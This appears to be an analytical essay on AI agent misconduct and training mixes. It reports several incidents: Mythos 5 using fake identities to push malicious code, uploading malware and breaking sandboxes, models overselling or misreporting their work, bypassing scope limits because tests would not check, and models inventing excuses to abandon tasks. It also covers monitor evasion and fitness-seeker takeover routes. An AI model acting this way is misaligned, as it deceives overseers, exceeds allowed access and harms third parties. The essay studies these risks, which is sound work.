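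In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which is public software that outsiders can propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also contacted other people directly and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

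The agent tried to gain access through people, even though this was a technical exercise with no human rater to please. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the exercise and that its deception was a by-product. The agent turned to the maintainer because the maintainer's approval controlled something it needed for the exercise, much as MACHIAVELLI's agents manipulated characters who were obstacles to scoring points. A developer who expected technical agents to misuse only machines would not have guarded against this.

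The case is weaker evidence against the claim about what training teaches. Mythos 5 is a general-purpose model, and it could have learned about fake identities from ordinary text, conversational training or security exercises. Human attackers also use fake identities, so a model that imitates an attacker may use them even if training never rewarded it for deceiving anyone.

It is also uncertain how far the agent recognized that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its conduct was closer to a move in a game. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

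Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. But agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed, so the error only partly explains the behaviour. The exercise was a technical task, but it was not well scoped, because the instructions didn't fully state what the agent was allowed to do.

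### Agents that oversell their work

Much less dramatic misconduct occurs in everyday technical work. In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new way of running several operations at once, and to test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code, which hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described the old code as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it admitted it hadn't.

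In another example of the same pattern, a model set up new computers with a script that reported errors, then told Greenblatt the job was done. Another model compared several solutions to a problem and didn't mention that one got its excellent score by cheating, though it confirmed this at once when he asked. In both cases, the model had the information and left it out of a report to someone who obviously needed it.

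Greenblatt also tried to make a model keep working until it had finished. He set up the software so that the model could stop only by writing a statement that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist. The model sometimes wrote the statement when it was false. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading reports sometimes convinced them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw cheating in well over half of attempts.

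This is apparent-success-seeking, and it affects users much as sycophancy does. A user who is told that a broken program works has received pleasant, false news, as has one who is told that her mediocre café plan is inspired. In neither case has the model gained control over anyone. Unlike the café example, though, Greenblatt's examples come from technical work, where the simplest form of specialization predicts tampered tests rather than reassuring prose.

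His explanation would partly support a more careful version of the claim. He suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where a grader may reward work that merely looks complete. He saw the problem mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily verify, and he expects much less of it in ordinary software work under close supervision. If he is right, the tasks were technical, but the grader had the weaknesses of a hurried human reviewer. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to mislead reviewers after training with a similarly weak grader, a program that ran only two easy tests.

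But Greenblatt also reports that agents on difficult tasks sometimes act more aggressively, by using access keys they shouldn't, deleting files or crossing security boundaries. He has seen this less often than Anthropic and others have, and thinks this conduct and overselling may have similar causes. If they do, that would count against specialization, but for now this is a conjecture.

The evidence is one expert's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, without systematic counts. Greenblatt used the models on unusually hard tasks and let them work unsupervised for long periods, which probably made the problems more common. Dishonest omissions are also hard to distinguish from poor work. The models were immediately honest when questioned directly, which suggests that at least some omissions were not due to simple ignorance, but the questions may also have prompted them to check something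 they hadn't considered. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce these problems on comparable tasks within a year, but he expected similar problems to persist where work is very hard to check.

### Why the incidents can't settle the cause

The five cases differ in much more than whether the system was chatting or doing technical work.

| Case | Setting | What is public about the training | Main conduct |
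|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Public chat service | User ratings added, along with other changes | Sycophancy |
| ROME | Reinforcement learning | Many details of the tasks and tests | Technical resource acquisition |
| Hugging Face attack | Security test, after earlier incidents in training | Little about the main model | Tampering and technical resource acquisition |
| AISI's exercise | Security test | No full account of the mix | Social influence |
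| Greenblatt's examples | A researcher's own projects | No full account of the mix | Apparent-success-seeking |

Investigators can't connect an incident with a kind of training unless they know how the model was trained, and developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training mixes. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI removed some information about that model's training from Wijk and colleagues' report to protect trade secrets. Such a system is called a technical agent because of the job it was doing at the time, but its training may also have included thousands of practice conversations.

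Technical agents also have more opportunities to take things. Suppose that a chat model and a technical agent are equally willing to take unauthorized access, and that each does so in one of every thousand opportunities. In a long technical run with 500 opportunities, the probability of at least one such act is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

In a chat with no such opportunity, the probability is zero.

The form of misconduct also affects whether anyone notices it. A firewall exposed ROME's mining, an overloaded server drew attention to OpenAI's agents, and unusual data traffic alerted AISI. Computer systems routinely produce such warnings, but there is no similar warning when a chatbot frightens a user away from her accountant. OpenAI recognized even the blatant flattery of its 2025 update only after release. Public incidents therefore probably understate social influence more than they do technical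 misconduct, so it is hard to compare the two by counting cases.

In several of the tests, AISI and OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. According to Understanding AI, the public versions would almost certainly refuse to carry out similar attacks. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter such behaviour.

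Removing a filter distorts a test less when the question is what training teaches. A filter that runs alongside a model can hide an inclination without changing it, so a test without the filter may reveal more about the model itself. But comparing the results with chatbot behavior is then unfair, because people mostly observe chatbots with their safeguards in place. A fair comparison would need chat and technical tests with the same safeguards and similar tools.

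Blocked tasks, rather than the type of training, may explain some of the worst conduct. OpenAI's first agent couldn't open the files it needed, many of the ExploitGym agents had impossible targets, and some of AISI's agents wrongly believed they had no permitted solution. A model that can't succeed honestly may try something else, whatever it was mainly trained to do. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a failing booking tool likewise led chat-trained models to lie. But blocked tasks don't explain ROME's mining, which its tasks didn't require, and some of AISI's agents also misbehaved on solvable tasks.

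Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving the same test to several finished models, some known mainly for reinforcement learning on checkable problems and others for training on human ratings. If the first group pursued power more often, that would suggest that the type of training matters. But the groups would usually also differ in size, age, original training text and safety training. A more capable model might find more ways to gain power, or realize more often that it was in a test. The groups would overlap too, because many current models receive both kinds of training.

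In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The models faced similar exercises, but the large gap between the first two may not be reliable. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and reused. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Even a reliable gap couldn't be attributed to the training mix, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways. It would show only that Mythos 5 behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test.

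According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has called for independent studies of whether misbehaviour stems from particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Such a study would need the developer's private records and versions of the model saved throughout training. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could compare the rewards that agents earned on the May training tasks with and without using the forbidden message board. If the board's users scored higher on the same tasks, and later versions of the model looked for such boards more often, reward would be a likely cause. If use of the board spread without raising rewards, the agents may simply have been responding to the messages they found. To learn whether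 conversational training would have had the same effect, OpenAI would still need to train a comparison copy on conversations.

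## Whether a shift toward scoped technical work lowers total risk

Shifting a model's training toward scoped technical work could lower total risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much harm each kind of misconduct does and how reliably developers catch it. None of the experiments so far has measured the effect directly, because none replaced conversational tasks with technical ones and then counted both kinds of misconduct.

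### Adding detection to the sum

To compare two training mixes, a developer can multiply three quantities for each form of misconduct and add the results:

total risk = F₁ × S₁ × U₁ + F₂ × S₂ × U₂

Here 1 stands for manipulating people and 2 for crossing technical boundaries, such as taking processors or using someone else's credentials. F is the share of uses in which the misconduct occurs, S is the severity of one case, and U is the chance that nobody catches it.

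Suppose, with invented figures, that a shift toward technical tasks cuts manipulation from 2% to 1.5% of uses and raises boundary-crossing from 1% to 3%. The developer catches 20% of manipulation and 80% of boundary-crossing, and a case of each does equal harm. Undetected misconduct before the shift is 2% × 0.8 + 1% × 0.2 = 1.8% of uses. Afterward it is 1.5% × 0.8 + 3% × 0.2, which is also 1.8%.

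Small changes in the assumptions tip the balance. The last row of the table is in weighted units, because it counts each boundary-crossing double.

| Assumption about boundary-crossing | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% caught, as harmful as manipulation | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% caught, as harmful as manipulation | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 80% caught, twice as harmful as manipulation | 2.0 | 2.4 |

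In all three rows, the shift raises the raw rate of misconduct from 3% to 4.5% of uses, so a developer who only counted cases would reject it even where it lowers risk. With these frequencies, the shift lowers risk only if the developer catches more than 1 − 0.2/S of boundary-crossings, where S is their severity relative to manipulation. The threshold is 80% if the two are equally harmful, 90% if boundary-crossing is twice as harmful, and 98% if it is ten times as harmful.

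The formula also counts caught misconduct as harmless, which is true only if someone stops it in time. If catching a boundary-crossing prevents half of its harm, the first row becomes 2.2 before the shift and 3.0 after it.

### What monitors catch

In September 2026, Anthropic published detection figures in an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine and was told it had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

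Anthropic ran the records of three incidents through monitors that it uses elsewhere. One monitor, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Another, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

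Persuasive writing can therefore hide technical misconduct, at least from a language model monitor. Anthropic built newer monitors after the first incidents were discovered, and these caught the behaviour reliably.

Records also help only if someone searches them properly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, in records that the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

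The assessment has no comparable figures for manipulation of ordinary users, so the 20% catch rate in the example is a guess. The catch rate may also depend on the training mix, because the metagaming that OpenAI observed during reinforcement learning could help a model recognise tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. If the shift lowered the catch rate for boundary-crossing from 90% to 80%, the second row of the table would rise from 1.7 to 1.8, and the benefit would disappear.

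### The case for the shift

Technical work is often easier to check than conversation. A program can test a repaired function on a thousand inputs, but no similar procedure can establish whether advice about a marriage was honest. Better checks stop training from rewarding bad work and expose bad work after release.

Permissions are also easier to state for scoped technical work. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

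In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to list the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false. If a model is told it has no internet access and then finds that it does, it may conclude that the internet it reached is fake.

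Finally, computers record technical actions, and software can stop them before they take effect. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. A monitor could also hold back a chatbot's message, but judging whether a message is manipulative is harder than checking a log for an attempt to connect to a forbidden server.

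These advantages apply only to technical work that is easy to check. Current AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, as Greenblatt wrote in his essay for Redwood Research. Moving training toward well-tested coding problems does not improve how AIs do those tasks, and customers will assign them anyway.

### The case against it

Technical training usually gives a model tools and a long time to use them. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Measuring risk by incidents per use counts such a run the same as a one-minute chat, which makes technical work look safer than it is.

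Technical training can also make each failure worse by teaching skills that help a model get past barriers. Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload its package. It tried to use payment credentials it had found and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then discovered a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. An employer would praise that persistence in an ordinary debugging task. Anthropic notes that security tests in particular favour models that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles.

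The habit also appears outside security work. Anthropic gave eight Claude models simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and server administration that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic doesn't publish the training mix of these models. But all of them can do technical work, so the wide range suggests that technical ability doesn't necessarily lead a model to cross boundaries.

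A less obvious drawback is that the model would have fewer occasions to learn restraint with people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in simulated workplaces where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declined to misbehave, but this lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

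They got a much better result by training on ordinary conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This lowered the rate to about 1% with a tenth as much text. Although the training contained only conversation, the model behaved better when it had tools and had to act. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

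A developer who cut conversations of this kind could therefore also lose some protection against technical misconduct. Cutting ordinary chat may do little harm, though. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of tools was largely responsible for the models' misconduct as agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the same chats made the training more effective, even though the tools were no help with the requests. Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, but the researchers report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

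### Models that only want to score well

The risk sum assumes that harm comes as separate acts, each of which someone either catches or misses. Alex Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research) describes several routes to disaster that don't fit this assumption. It considers "fitness-seekers", models whose main goal is to perform well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high reward on the current task.

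Some evidence suggests that models are moving in this direction. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what their grader wants, without special prompting. We can't tell from this reasoning whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are safer than schemers, which pretend to be well behaved while pursuing a long-term goal that requires controlling the world. A developer can often satisfy a fitness-seeker by giving it a high score. Its copies have little reason to help one another, because each cares about its own reward. Its misconduct also tends to be visible early, as with any model that cares only about the current episode. But Mallen describes four ways such models could still help to disempower people.

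He calls the most immediate one "Potemkin work", in which a fitness-seeker does good work only where someone might check. Developers can test whether a change makes an AI system more capable, but it is much harder to test whether a plan for controlling that system is sound. If they give both kinds of work to fitness-seekers, capabilities may advance while safety research only appears to. People could lose control this way without any model having manipulated a user or crossed a boundary, so neither term of the sum would include this risk. Training on more checkable tasks wouldn't prevent it either, because the problem arises in tasks that people can't check.

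Another danger is instability. One copy might acquire an ambitious goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal to others through shared memory, messages or code. A very low frequency is then little comfort. If the chance is one in a million per use, the chance that it happens at least once in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A monitor that catches 99% of ordinary misconduct might miss the one case that spreads.

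Mallen uses "manipulation" for a third danger, in which the AI is the one manipulated. Satisfying a fitness-seeker takes few resources, so bribing it does too. A person or another AI system could promise it reward in return for help in taking power from the developers. The promise might be credible, since rewarding a model takes almost no resources.

A very capable fitness-seeker might take control to secure its reward, which Mallen calls "outcome enforcement". Even if people would probably give it what it wanted, force could be more reliable because people are unpredictable. Copies that care only about their own rewards would have to cooperate, but Mallen expects sufficiently capable ones to find a way.

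Mallen describes the whole analysis as speculative. None of the four routes depends on whether a model was trained on conversation or code. The size of the task matters more, for the same reason that a second server is worth acquiring only in a long task. This favors scoped work on any subject. Mallen therefore suggests dividing a large project, such as advancing AI capabilities, among agents with small tasks and small budgets, although they would coordinate less well.

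The benefit could disappear if developers train agents continually on their real work. Mallen points out that if the reward depends on the success of the whole project, an agent might treat the project as one long task. Its copies would then have a reason to cooperate, even if each written assignment was narrow.

### Teaching good behaviour before technical training

Developers could also keep the same mix of training tasks and change what a model learns beforehand. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% articles and stories about AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high. Asked to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, these models chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the added text.

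The effect survived later training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained with the added text chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without it. But Tice and colleagues did not train their models with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the kind of training that a shift toward technical work would increase.

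*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes an experiment on midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later, more specialised training. The researchers made three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another was trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

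| Kind of test | Result after technical training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the documents | The version that read about good AI did best and the one that read about bad AI did worst, by small margins |
| Conversation | Both versions that read documents did at least as well as the one that read none, and were usually similar to each other |
| Acting with tools | No significant difference on average |

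The tests with tools included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. This cheating is the behaviour that matters most here, and reading about honest AI systems did not reliably prevent it. In conversation, reading about bad AI sometimes helped as much as reading about good AI, or more. The team suggests that any discussion of misconduct may make a model notice the subject more and so learn good behaviour faster later.

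One result supports the shift. As the technical reinforcement learning went on, behaviour improved on every conversational test except one about blackmail. More technical training evidently doesn't have to make a model behave worse with people, even without safety training alongside it. However, part of the improvement could come from the model getting better at recognising tests, and the study didn't include a version trained on conversations for comparison.

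OpenAI may also have used too little training text. It trained its versions on about 340 million tokens, or pieces of words, while Tice and colleagues trained theirs on about 5.5 billion. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added the documents only in the last tenth of this early training, so the amount may not be the whole explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Anthropic's principles, followed by examples of good conversations. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning and grew. But that reinforcement learning used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's used mathematics and code. The companies also used different documents and models. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same documents, then train some copies on harmlessness and others on code. If the good behaviour faded only in the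 copies trained on code, that would be a real drawback of shifting training toward technical work. Mallen expects something like this, because reinforcement learning can weaken earlier habits that receive little reward.

### Repairing tasks instead of replacing them

Anthropic has changed its technical training in ways that don't require doing more or less of it. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had also collected a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Both behaviors are attempts to impress a judge, and the first appeared in coding work, where one might have expected tampering instead.

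By spring, the company was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it paused all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in its training mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It put the flagged environments back only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

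After the security incidents became public in July, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks for models it hadn't yet released. By the end of August, it had resumed most of this training, but some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand or an improved monitor was ready. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

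In the risk sum, repairing an environment should lower the frequency of misconduct, a monitor lowers the chance of missing it, and a stronger sandbox limits its severity. The summer pause mainly concerned monitoring and containment, so it may have left the models' inclinations largely unchanged. Anthropic has not published a comparison of misconduct before and after the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

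Using monitors during training also creates a risk that a model will learn to evade them. Filtering out invented bookings similarly led Williams and colleagues' model to talk users out of booking. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid rewarding evasion, but does not explain how.

There is better evidence on the danger of leaving bad environments in place. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. In other simulations, it tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons, so its misconduct wasn't only technical.

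Another language model simulated the results of every action in these tests, which may have made them less realistic. The experiment also didn't include a copy trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, so the effect of cheating can't be separated from the effect of that much extra technical training. Still, the ordinary models also had plenty of technical training, and they didn't attack. If flawed environments are the main cause, a developer could lower the risk from technical work by repairing them, and could raise it by rushing to add thousands of new environments to replace conversations.

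### When the reward ignores the scope

A task can state its limits clearly and still reward a model for breaking them, as Shen's experiments with capped requests showed. Suppose an agent has to install a program but may use only one folder, and the program can't run from that folder. In 16 attempts, the agent stops and reports the problem 12 times and succeeds by breaking the limit 4 times. If the grader checks only whether the program runs, the average score is 0.25. Relative to that average, each violation counts as +0.75 and each honest report as −0.25, so training pushes the model to ignore its written scope.

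If the grader gives 1 for an honest report and 0 for a violation, the average is 0.75. Relative to that average, an honest report counts as +0.25 and a violation as −0.75. The instructions and the mix of technical and conversational tasks are the same in both cases.

Anthropic has found models exploiting this gap in its own training. It used an AI classifier to find episodes in which the model's reasoning acknowledged a limit but then justified bypassing it. For Mythos 5, the classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The most common argument, in 42.1% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In one case, the model reasoned that closing and restarting a program broke the rules, but that only the final state of the files would be graded. Because the rate didn't rise, there is no clear sign that reward was strengthening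 this behaviour.

Anthropic also has environments that reward respect for limits. Its staff take an ordinary task, make it impossible by adding a legitimate barrier, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the barrier. They trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this type and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

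In a later comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with more of these environments. An AI grader scored how badly the model twisted evidence or rules to justify what it was doing, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the halfway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the copy with the added environments. These scores rate the model's reasoning and don't measure how often it crossed a boundary. Training also penalized the released model for unnecessary questions, which might have discouraged it from asking what it was allowed to do.

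Rewarding a model for stopping can also make it give up too easily. Anthropic worried about this when it left the environments out, but it no longer thinks they made the model much lazier. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes, the model invented an excuse to abandon a task. A developer could guard against both faults by pairing each blocked task with a solvable one that looks similar at first. If half the tasks are blocked, a model that always gives up earns half the reward, and so does one that finishes every task by any means available. Only a model that checks whether the barrier is real can earn the full reward. The same design would work in conversation. The café assistant could see both sound and hopeless plans, and would earn its reward on a hopeless plan only by telling the owner that it won't work.
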